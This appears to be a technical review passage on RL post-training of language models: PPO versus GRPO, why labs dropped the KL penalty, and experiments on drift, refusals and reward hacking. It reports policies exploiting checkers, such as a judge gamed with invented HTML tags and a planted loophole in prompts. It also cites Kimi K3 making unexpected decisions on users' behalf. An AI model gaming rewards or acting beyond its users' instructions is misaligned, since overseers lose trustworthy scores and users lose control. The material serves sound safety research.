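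B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the best match the method could reach with unlimited rollouts. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. At a batch size of 16, PPO's match is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.20. At 4,096, PPO's is 0.89 and GRPO's is 0.95. GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch size of about 1,180.

The researchers tested this on two simulated control tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model doing mathematics, and a 4-billion-parameter agent that carries out tasks by typing terminal commands. They also varied how much PPO relied on the critic's intermediate predictions. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

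| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
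| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO at small batch sizes. At large ones, GRPO matched PPO and beat the version that relied most on its critic. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, GRPO overtook the most critic-reliant PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah, a more complex simulation of a running robot, PPO that relied lightly on its critic still led at the largest batch size when episodes lasted 25 or 200 actions.

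Which method needs less compute depends on the budget in the same way. For the terminal agent, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours used to pretrain the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. A lab that trained only one model would need 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18% to 29% less compute.

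The language model experiments used one starting model for each task, and the terminal results come from a single training run for each setting. The researchers also did not vary the critic's size, so they did not test whether a much smaller one would keep the benefit.

### How expensive rollouts changed the argument

When DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the model's answers were at most 1,024 tokens long. An agent's rollout can run to tens of thousands of tokens, with pauses while commands execute. In the terminal experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours. The estimates exclude the processor time that the agent's sandboxes needed, which grows with the number of rollouts.

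A critic therefore saves compute only if the rollouts it avoids would have used more compute than the critic does. At the largest batch size, PPO used between 22% and 41% more compute than GRPO. If that overhead holds and compute scales with the number of rollouts, a critic offsets its own compute once it reduces the rollouts needed by 18% to 29%. In the comparison at small budgets, the critic reduced them by three quarters.

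If the same percentages applied to R1, a critic would have added roughly $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of its training. This estimate is rough because R1 was a far larger model working on different tasks. It suggests that DeepSeek's saving was small compared with the usual cost of developing a leading model, and that memory and engineering effort may have mattered more than the cost of GPU time.

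Groups cause a second problem for agents, because GRPO cannot calculate an advantage until the slowest rollout in the group has finished. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) avoids groups because of this delay and because they require several long software sessions for each task. It uses an approach from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or SAO, which trains on one rollout per prompt and brings back a critic to supply the baseline. With no group to wait for, training can use each rollout sooner, before the policy has changed much. The SAO paper also tests the method in a simulation of learning during use, when an agent's surroundings change.

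The new critics can need much less memory than the one DeepSeek removed. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* uses a small output layer that takes the policy's internal activations as input, so the critic adds almost no memory. The paper calls this a reasonable engineering trade-off and does not claim the method is better than GRPO in general.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several repairs, including limiting the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards. With one answer per prompt, it matched or exceeded group-based methods on models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. The comparisons give each method the same number of rollouts but, as the paper acknowledges, do not count the critic's memory and computation. *CAPO* (2026) uses extra GPU memory to judge an agent's individual decisions, and reports consistent gains on a range of agent tasks.

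Some of these methods give the critic information that the policy cannot see, such as a reference solution. *Le Critique* (2026) does this and, according to Wei and colleagues, combines the critic's baseline with a group average. Their own experiments suggest that the extra information helps the critic far more than the policy. By the end of an answer, a critic with the solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for one without it, but the resulting policies' accuracy differed by less than a point.

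An untrained critic still hurts training. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced SAO without its large-scale critic pretraining, which outsiders could not obtain, and found that it consistently lagged behind GRPO early in training. The paper therefore starts with group averages and switches to single rollouts once the critic is accurate. The switch helped with long sequences of tool use but made little difference to reasoning in a single answer.

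### Whether the critic matters for safety

DeepSeek, ByteDance, and Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics, terminal tasks and compute. None of them tested whether removing the critic changed refusals, honesty or reward hacking, so their results provide no evidence that removing it makes models more or less safe.

There is also little theoretical reason to expect a large difference when the critic serves only as a baseline, since a group average can serve as one too. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward, but PPO with an accurate critic would learn almost nothing from those answers either. For example, if a policy refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain only refusals. GRPO gives those refusals an advantage of zero, and a critic that had learned the 99% rate would give them only 0.01.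 When one of the 16 answers does comply, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.9.

The critic affects the direction of training when λ is below 1, because its predictions then stand in for part of the reward. Wen and colleagues at Stanford University let the critic's prediction stand in for the whole reward. The policy continues an unfinished answer by up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic scores the result. Training can use that score without waiting for the rest of the answer, which may be up to 50,000 tokens long. On olympiad-level proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generation, and eventually reached 20.6%.

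This saving means the policy no longer has an independent scorer. The same network acts as both policy and critic, making its prediction in response to a special prompt, so each update to the policy can also change how it scores itself. On problems where the critic has proved accurate, the network also learns from its own average predictions. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a frozen critic, the policy quickly learned to exploit the critic's score.

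Wen and colleagues included safeguards against inaccurate scores. The critic replaces the real reward on a problem only after its recent errors have been small and the policy has solved that problem at least once. By default, training still generates complete answers for a quarter of those problems and checks them against the real reward. These checks use some of the generation that the method is meant to save, and the researchers note that the checks can be switched off.

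## Why GLM-5, Kimi and others removed the KL penalty

DeepSeek trained R1 with a weak KL penalty and replaced the reference model every 400 updates. Other teams have removed the penalty from reinforcement learning, so they no longer need a reference model. The reasons they gave mostly concern how fast the model learns and how well it scores.

### Rewards from verifiers

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral all dropped the KL penalty in the first half of 2025. Second-hand accounts give two reasons. The first is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, which the penalty hinders. The second, which Dr. GRPO and Magistral reportedly mention, is that keeping a reference model takes extra compute and memory.

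Lambert likewise says that developers often dropped the penalty when training reasoning models so that the models would learn better. He adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A learned reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, but a program that checks the final number against the correct one works equally well however unusual the reasoning.

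This argument leaves out another function of the penalty, which is to discourage changes that the reward does not measure. A mathematics verifier gives a correct answer the same score whether or not the model would still refuse a dangerous request. Verifiers can also have loopholes, especially in agent tasks, where the model can act on the files and programs that the check depends on.

### GLM-5's loss

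GLM-5, which Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Its developers based the reasoning stage of training on GRPO and a technique called IcePop. *GLM-5* (2026) says that they removed the original IcePop's KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", but it does not support this claim with a comparison of training with and without the penalty.

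For each token, the remaining loss is

loss = −pop(m) · min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A )

As in GRPO, A is the answer's advantage, and ρ compares the token's probability before and after an update. The new quantity, m, compares two calculations that ought to agree:

m = π_train / π_infer

Labs generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they round numbers and order operations differently, so their probabilities differ slightly. GLM-5's developers also generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers to save time, which adds to the rounding differences. For each token, let m be the training program's probability divided by the generation program's. The update weights the token by pop(m), which equals m when m lies between 0.5 and 2, and zero otherwise. If the generation program gave a token a probability of 0.10 and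 the training program calculates 0.12, m is 1.2 and the token counts almost normally. If the training program calculates 0.03, m is 0.3 and the policy learns nothing from that token.

Such mismatches can be very harmful in GLM-5's attention mechanism, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens to read for each new token. With fast selection code that could return different results on identical inputs, performance dropped drastically after only a few training steps, so the developers switched to a slightly slower routine that always selects the same tokens when given the same input.

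GLM-5 then learned agent tasks, such as fixing software, with generation and training running at the same time on separate GPUs. The generation program could receive new weights several times during one long rollout, so different parts of it could come from different versions of the policy. Calculating ρ exactly would have required keeping all those versions, which the developers considered infeasible. Instead, they used the probabilities recorded during generation and masked any token whose probability had since changed too much. They also discarded rollouts that had begun too many versions ago.

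Here, saving resources was an explicit reason for dropping old versions of the policy, which would have accumulated throughout training. That reason does not apply to a fixed reference model, which is a single copy.

### What Kimi's losses contain

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, never removed the penalty in a single step. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, introduced a loss that measures movement from the previous version of the policy, and the company used it again for Kimi K2 later that year. For an answer y to a prompt x, K2's loss is

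loss = ( r(x, y) − r̄ − τ · log[ π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ] )²

Here r̄ is the average reward of the answers to the same prompt, π_old is the policy that generated them, and τ sets the strength of the restraint. If a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and τ is 1, the loss for this answer is zero when the logarithm equals 0.75, meaning the current policy is about 2.1 times as likely as π_old to generate it. Any further increase in that likelihood raises the loss.

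Kimi's loss is closely related to a KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, at the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty against π_old, the only remaining loss comes from using the average reward as the baseline instead of the value that would make the probabilities add up to 1. Kimi's method therefore penalises divergence from π_old, a model that changes every round. It needs no extra model in memory, since the lab can record π_old's probabilities when it generates the answers.

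K2's training included a supervised loss on hand-picked examples as another safeguard against forgetting, much like the pretraining gradients that OpenAI added for InstructGPT.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) changes the loss to work on individual tokens. Apart from a scaling factor, training maximises the sum over tokens of

Clip( π/π_old ) · ( r(x, y) − r̄ ) − τ · ( log[ π/π_old ] )²

The second term still penalizes movement from the previous policy. The first now contains a mask that removes the reward's effect on any token whose log-ratio lies outside a fixed interval. K2.5's mask applies at both ends of the interval, whatever the sign of the advantage, whereas PPO's clipping stops only updates that would push a ratio further in the direction the advantage favours. Moonshot added the mask because of the mismatch between training and generation software, and found it "essential for maintaining training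 stability" in long tasks with many tool calls.

Lambert summarises the recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. The losses of K2 and K2.5 have no reference policy, but "no KL penalty" is true of them only if it means a penalty against a fixed model. Both losses still limit how far the model moves from the previous policy, and K3, released in July 2026, may do so too.

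Kimi (2026) warned in its K3 announcement that the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets minor problems or unclear instructions. It attributed this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. It did not mention the KL penalty, and a fixed reference model might not have prevented the behaviour. But rewarding a model for finishing tasks does little to preserve an earlier model's caution.

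### DeepSeek-V3.2's corrected penalty

DeepSeek kept the penalty against a reference model and changed how it calculated it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies a fault in D, the estimate of the KL divergence from the GRPO section. The fault appears when the policy has become far less likely than the reference model to write a token. Differentiating D with respect to log π shows how strongly the estimate pushes the token's probability back up. Before multiplying by β, the push is

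π_ref/π − 1

If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.0005, the token's weight in the KL penalty's gradient is the ratio of the two minus one, or 999. Such tokens are rare in training, but each can dominate an update. DeepSeek found that these noisy updates accumulated, lowered the quality of later answers and made training unstable.

The correction multiplies D by ρ, and the push becomes

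ρ · log( π_ref/π )

If the policy has not changed since it wrote the answer, ρ is 1 and the push in this example is 6.9. The corrected estimate also gives the right average when the policy has changed, because it reweights old answers by how likely the current policy is to write them.

This finding makes comparisons from before the correction harder to interpret. A team that saw training improve after dropping GRPO's original KL term may have removed a faulty estimate along with the constraint.

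DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could improve performance. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage. A lab that combines domains this way can relax the penalty on mathematics problems, where a rule checks the answer, and keep it on general requests, where V3.2's reward came from a language model applying a rubric. But all the prompts train the same weights, so training on mathematics without a penalty can still change how the model handles other requests.

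V3.2's developers combined the KL penalty with masking, which ignored an answer if it had a negative advantage and the policy had already become much less likely to write it. They reasoned that a model learns most from its own current mistakes and can be misled by mistakes it has largely stopped making. The masking limited recent change in the policy while the penalty discouraged total change, so the masking did not make the penalty redundant.

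Labs can no longer rely on short training runs to limit how far a model drifts from its starting point, so the total change matters more. DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining compute, compared with about 1.6% for InstructGPT's PPO run.

### TMax and collapse in long agent tasks

The clearest report of a trade-off comes from TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal. Lambert, one of its developers, says a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe removed the penalty by setting β to zero.

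The penalty therefore helped stabilise training, but the team gave it up for a higher score. They could do so because they traced the collapses mainly to a different kind of drift, between the policy being updated and the one that had produced the rollout. The two policies could differ because terminal tasks often took more than 20 turns, generation overlapped with training, and generation and training used different software. Training was stable on tasks with fewer than five model turns and grew more unstable beyond ten.

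Small differences matter more in long rollouts because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer differ by a factor of about 22,000. Real differences partly cancel, but rollouts keep getting longer. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens.

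A KL penalty against the starting model corrects this mismatch only indirectly. It can pull the policy back towards a stable model, but it does not compare the policy with the program that generated the data.

### How DPPO chooses which tokens to mask

IcePop and K2.5 both mask tokens based on a ratio of probabilities. Lambert explains that this ratio is noisy because it depends on the single token that was sampled. It can also become extreme when probabilities are low. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004, the ratio is 4, although the policy's behaviour has barely changed. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio is only 0.67, although the policy now samples other tokens far more often. A mask that allows ratios from 0.5 to 2 would discard the first token and keep the second.

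DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), another 2026 method, uses the size of the change in probability instead. In its simplest form, it treats each step as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, and measures

| π(token) − π_rollout(token) |

The first token in the example then has a value of 0.0003 and the second a value of 0.3. With a limit of, say, 0.1, DPPO would keep the first and mask the second. The limit therefore tracks real changes in the policy more closely, but it still only covers changes since the rollout.

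Researchers outside the large labs have also adopted masking. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) combines PPO-style clipping with a mask taken from Zhipu's work. With both, the model kept improving past 75 iterations, which it did not do with a simpler objective. The paper tracks the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the rollouts, but does not penalize it.

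### Small steps and total drift

Masks limit how much the policy learns from data that no longer matches it. Like PPO's clipping, they do not keep it near the model that training began with. After N updates, the total change in a token's probability is the product of all the changes along the way:

π_N/π_0 = (π_1/π_0) · (π_2/π_1) · … · (π_N/π_{N−1})

Even when each update can change a probability only by a limited amount, the changes can compound over many updates. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time, and each update can multiply that probability by as little as 0.8. After 14 updates, the probability could fall to about 4%, although every update stayed within the permitted range. A KL penalty against the original model would by then be large and would keep pushing the probability back up.

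Kimi's penalty against the previous policy has the same limitation. If each round reached the optimum for a KL penalty of strength τ, and the rewards stayed the same, N rounds would produce

π_N(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( N · r(x, y) / τ )

This is the closed-form solution from the background section with β = τ/N. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, then with τ = 1 the better answer is 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round and about 22,000 times as likely after ten. With a fixed reference model and β = 1, the ratio would stay at 2.7 however many rounds the lab ran. DeepSeek relaxed the constraint in the same way by periodically replacing R1's reference model.

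IcePop's check uses a ratio, m, that compares the outputs of the same weights run in two programs, so it does not measure learning. If the programs agreed perfectly, m would be 1 however much training had changed the policy.

| What the method compares | Used in | What it can restrain |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights in training and generation software | GLM-5, reasoning stage | Errors from mismatched software |
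| The current policy and the one that wrote the rollout | GLM-5's agent training, Kimi K2.5, DPPO | Recent change and mismatched software |
| The current policy and a fixed earlier model | InstructGPT, Llama 2-Chat | Total change since that model |

Lambert points out that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the policy's starting point, because the policy learns from its own answers. He shows a run on OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with β set to zero. Over about a million rollouts, the reward rose, while the KL divergence from the reference model rose at first and then fluctuated. He considers this a healthy pattern. However, this tendency doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay close, and a divergence averaged over training prompts could hide a large change on a few dangerous ones.

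The OLMo run also shows that a lab can drop the KL penalty and still measure drift. To track total drift, the lab could periodically run the original model on a small sample of answers, including answers to prompts not used in training. This would take far less compute than scoring every rollout.

### Settings in open-source code

Many teams start from existing training code, so its settings can influence whether they use a penalty. Lambert's examples show that practice has changed, though not uniformly to β = 0. TRL, a widely used library, once included a controller that adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a target, as OpenAI's 2019 code had done. TRL's developers deleted the controller in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, uses a fixed β of 0.05, but the OLMo run with no penalty used the same codebase.

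Removing the controller affects even teams that keep a KL penalty. A controller adjusts β to hold the policy at a distance from the reference model that the developer chooses. With a fixed β, the developer sets only the strength of the penalty, and how far the policy moves depends on the reward and the length of the run. A value copied from an old recipe can therefore allow much more drift in a longer run. Setting β to zero is simpler still, because the code doesn't need to load a reference model.

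### How much the reference model cost

By the byte counts in the background section, training GLM-5's 744 billion parameters takes about 11.9 TB of memory, and a frozen reference model would add 1.5 TB. Leaving out the reference model saves 11% of the combined total, or the memory of about 19 GPUs with 80 GB each. That is a small expense for a lab that trains models of this size.

The time saving is probably smaller. A forward pass takes about a third as many operations as a training update. In the two GRPO settings that Iso and colleagues timed, an update took about 31 seconds, so a reference pass over the same answers would take about 10 seconds, or 5% to 7% of a step. Long agent rollouts may reduce that share further, since the GPUs also wait for tools to run.

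By these estimates, memory and compute are weak reasons on their own for removing the penalty, although the Dr. GRPO and Magistral papers mention them. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning. TMax's developers removed it to improve the final reward, which is also why DeepSeek weakened it in mathematics. Moonshot cited stability as the reason for K2.5's mask.

Faster learning also saves compute. If a policy trained without the penalty reaches the same score in 20% fewer updates, the lab saves 20% of its generation and training time, several times more than it saves by skipping the reference pass. A limited compute budget can therefore favour removing the penalty even when the reference model takes little compute to run.

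## What experiments show about the KL penalty and safety

Labs that dropped the KL penalty mostly said the penalty slowed learning. Whether they also lost protection depends on how much the penalty had been restraining the model, which can change sharply with a small change in β.

Suppose a policy can earn reward dishonestly, for example by printing text that confuses the checker. The reference model produces this exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit earns 1 point more than any other answer. By the closed-form optimum from the background section, its final probability is

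q = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ), with p = 0.000001

| β | Final probability of the exploit | Penalty for using it every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.38 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 0.97 |
| 0.04 | 99.999% | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.01 |

The last column shows why the jump occurs. A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, from the reference model. The penalty is β times this divergence, so once β falls below about 0.072, the exploit adds more reward than the penalty removes. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 for its mathematics model and 0.001 for R1.

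The example assumes that all other answers get the same reward. With a verifier that gives 0 or 1, a correct answer gets as much reward as the exploit. If the reference model already solves half the problems, the probabilities of both kinds of answer rise by the same factor, and the exploit's probability ends up at no more than two in a million. Exploits therefore raise the reward mainly on problems that the policy rarely solves.

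The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it may never do. A policy can't learn an exploit it never tries, so short runs gave early labs some protection, whatever their β. If each rollout had a constant one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts would have had a 23% chance of including it at least once. For R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, the chance would have been over 99%.

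### Early work on over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study, which the DPO section introduced, gave the first careful measurements of what the penalty does. As the researchers optimised policies against a learned "proxy" reward model, the proxy score kept rising, while the score from the gold-standard model that stood in for people rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

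gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend mainly on the proxy's size. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies put the peak further out and made it higher.

Most of these runs used no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given distance from the start, but its gold score at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same gold-score curve, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a lab can drop the penalty and use a held-out evaluator to decide when to stop.

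Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, modeled the reward as true quality plus an error and found that whether a limit on KL divergence can work depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of being at least t. Errors of a million or more then occur once in 10¹² answers. A policy that raises their frequency to one in 100,000 gains 10 points of average reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015. Few KL penalties would be strong enough to prevent this. If the tail is light, with a chance of exp(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10.

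"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no better than it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty does improve true quality. The open reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed failure is more of a concern for future rewards than for existing ones. It can't arise with a verifier that gives 0 or 1, or a judge that scores from 1 to 5, because the error is bounded. GRPO also limits outliers, since no advantage in a group of eight answers can exceed 2.65.

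### One penalty, three kinds of reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It compares small Qwen2.5 models trained with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with its own alternative. It repeats the comparison with a learned reward model, a language model acting as judge, and a rule that checks answers.

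Their alternative, gradient regularisation, rests on the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. It subtracts a term proportional to the squared length of the gradient:

objective = E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which training would change the parameters to raise it. On a sharp peak, slight changes to the parameters produce large gradients, so the term steers training towards flatter regions. The term uses no reference model.

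The chat scores below are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. The mathematics scores are accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

| Reward | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
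| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

With a learned reward model, the KL penalty helped at every size. Ackermann and colleagues chose the stopping point of every chat run by its win rate during training, so early stopping alone cannot explain the gain. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result. They also searched for the best strength of each regulariser, so regularised training got more attempts than unregularised training.

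The KL penalty mattered most with the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without the penalty, the 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% in a single run. In the smaller policy's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the policy had learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The 0.5B mathematics results are averages of three runs.

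When a rule replaced the judge, the KL penalty made the 0.5B policy worse by almost 8 points and left the 1.5B policy about the same. This supports the labs' argument that policies trained with verifiers need less restraint, at least for mathematics problems with one known answer.

Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison and added little to training time. In one set-up with eight GPUs, it raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also be wrong across a broad, flat region, which the method doesn't address.

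### A loophole in the prompt

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001 in every run) stops a policy from taking an obvious shortcut. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained a planted loophole, and measured its true performance on prompts without the loophole.

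The model found the loophole within about 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. True reward peaked at 0.51, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and reached zero after two. With gradient regularisation, true reward was still 0.39 after one pass, but it also reached zero after two. Deng and colleagues' own method kept true reward above 0.5. It takes a few supervised steps on clean data, records the main directions in which those steps change the parameters, and restricts later updates to those directions.

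The study is preliminary and has no run with β = 0 or a stronger penalty, but it shows that keeping a KL term in the code is not enough. By the arithmetic of the opening example, a β of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 0.01 for an exploit that began at one in a million. Exploiting a loophole written into the prompt is likely to start out far more common, which would make the penalty even smaller.

### Checks that recognise only one right action

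Many agent tasks have verifiers that are only partly reliable. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate phones and websites from screenshots. At each step, the reward compared the agent's action with the one a person had demonstrated. Several taps may be equally good, but only the demonstrated one earns full reward, so a high score reliably indicates a good action, but a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a bad one.

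Running an agent on real tasks is slow, so developers would like to predict its success from recorded steps. Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the success rate:

success ≥ 1 − H · C · ( 1 − M − η )

H is the maximum number of steps, M is the share of recorded steps on which the agent matches the demonstration, and η is the probability of valid actions other than the demonstrated one. C measures how much more often the agent visits some screens than the recordings do. If H is 10, M and η add up to 0.99, and C is 1, the bound is 90%. If C rises to 3 because the agent visits unfamiliar screens, the bound drops to 70%, even though the score on the recorded steps is unchanged. A KL limit restrains the growth of C and keeps η small.

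Reward during training rose almost identically with and without the KL penalty, but scores on recorded and live tasks worsened only without it. Across saved versions of the 3B and 7B agents, the correlation between recorded and live performance was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53.

The gap between the two correlations, 0.89 and 0.63, could be due to chance. The reported significance levels imply about 14 saved versions in each group. By a standard test, groups of that size would show a gap at least this large about one time in nine even if the true correlations were equal. The test also assumes that the versions are independent, and versions from the same run are not.

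The best penalty was also small. On AndroidWorld, a test with just over a hundred phone tasks, the 3B agent succeeded 21.7% of the time at β = 0, 25.2% at 0.001, 21.7% at 0.01 and 20.0% at 0.05. At 0.001, the agent completed about four more tasks than it did with no penalty.

The correlation is more relevant to safety than the success rate, because developers judge a model largely by tests that take fewer resources than real use. Those tests may be less informative when a policy has moved far from familiar behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not examine whether the same holds for tests of refusals or honesty.

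### Guardrails after training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon measured refusals directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared models' answers to five sets of harmful prompts before and after training with verifiable rewards. One automatic judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another labelled it harmful or not.

On average, training with verifiable rewards lowered the harmfulness score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points. In two models that had instead learned reasoning by supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.83 and the share by 25 points. Cho and colleagues concluded that verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening a model's guardrails.

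The average combines models that began in very different states. The largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts, shows how much they differ:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
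| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a model that complied with most harmful requests to begin with. The 32B assistant was the safest before training, and afterward its rate of harmful answers on the largest set rose by more than half, a change well outside the standard errors. Its results on the other four sets, which are much smaller, barely changed. This is still far better than the supervised models did, but part of the difference may be due to how little the 32B model learned. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the supervised models reached 91.6% and 93.2%.

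Cho and colleagues also offered a proof that safety is preserved. If s is the probability that a line of reasoning leads to a safe answer, g the probability that it leads to a rewarded one, and w = exp(g/β), then at the optimum

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both the covariance and the average taken over the reference model's answers. When safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. The assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, where few solutions are dangerous. It fails for reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour is what earns the reward. If a reference model acts safely 95% of the time, and safe attempts succeed half the time while unsafe ones succeed 80% of the time, a policy trained to keep only successful attempts acts safely 92% of the time.

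The proof also treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover the effect of mathematics training on how the model answers dangerous requests.

Cho and colleagues used tiny penalties, with β = 0.0001 for the 7B models they trained themselves and 0.001 for the 32B one. At 0.0001, a KL divergence of 100 lowers the reward by only 0.01. The study also did not vary β to test its effect, so it is better evidence about verifiable rewards with almost no penalty than about the penalty itself.

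### How GRPO's penalty lets exploits through

Comparisons with and without a penalty also depend on whether the penalty works as intended. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers found that GRPO's original KL estimate, D, pushes far too hard when a token has become much rarer than under the reference model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe a fault in the other direction. When an answer has become much more common, the correct penalty and GRPO's term push it back with strengths

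log( π/π_ref ) and 1 − π_ref/π

before multiplying by β. If an exploit rises from one in a million to one in two, the correct push is 13.1. GRPO's is 0.999998 and can never exceed 1. Liu and colleagues note that this weakness tends to appear late in training, when the policy's probabilities have risen above the reference model's.

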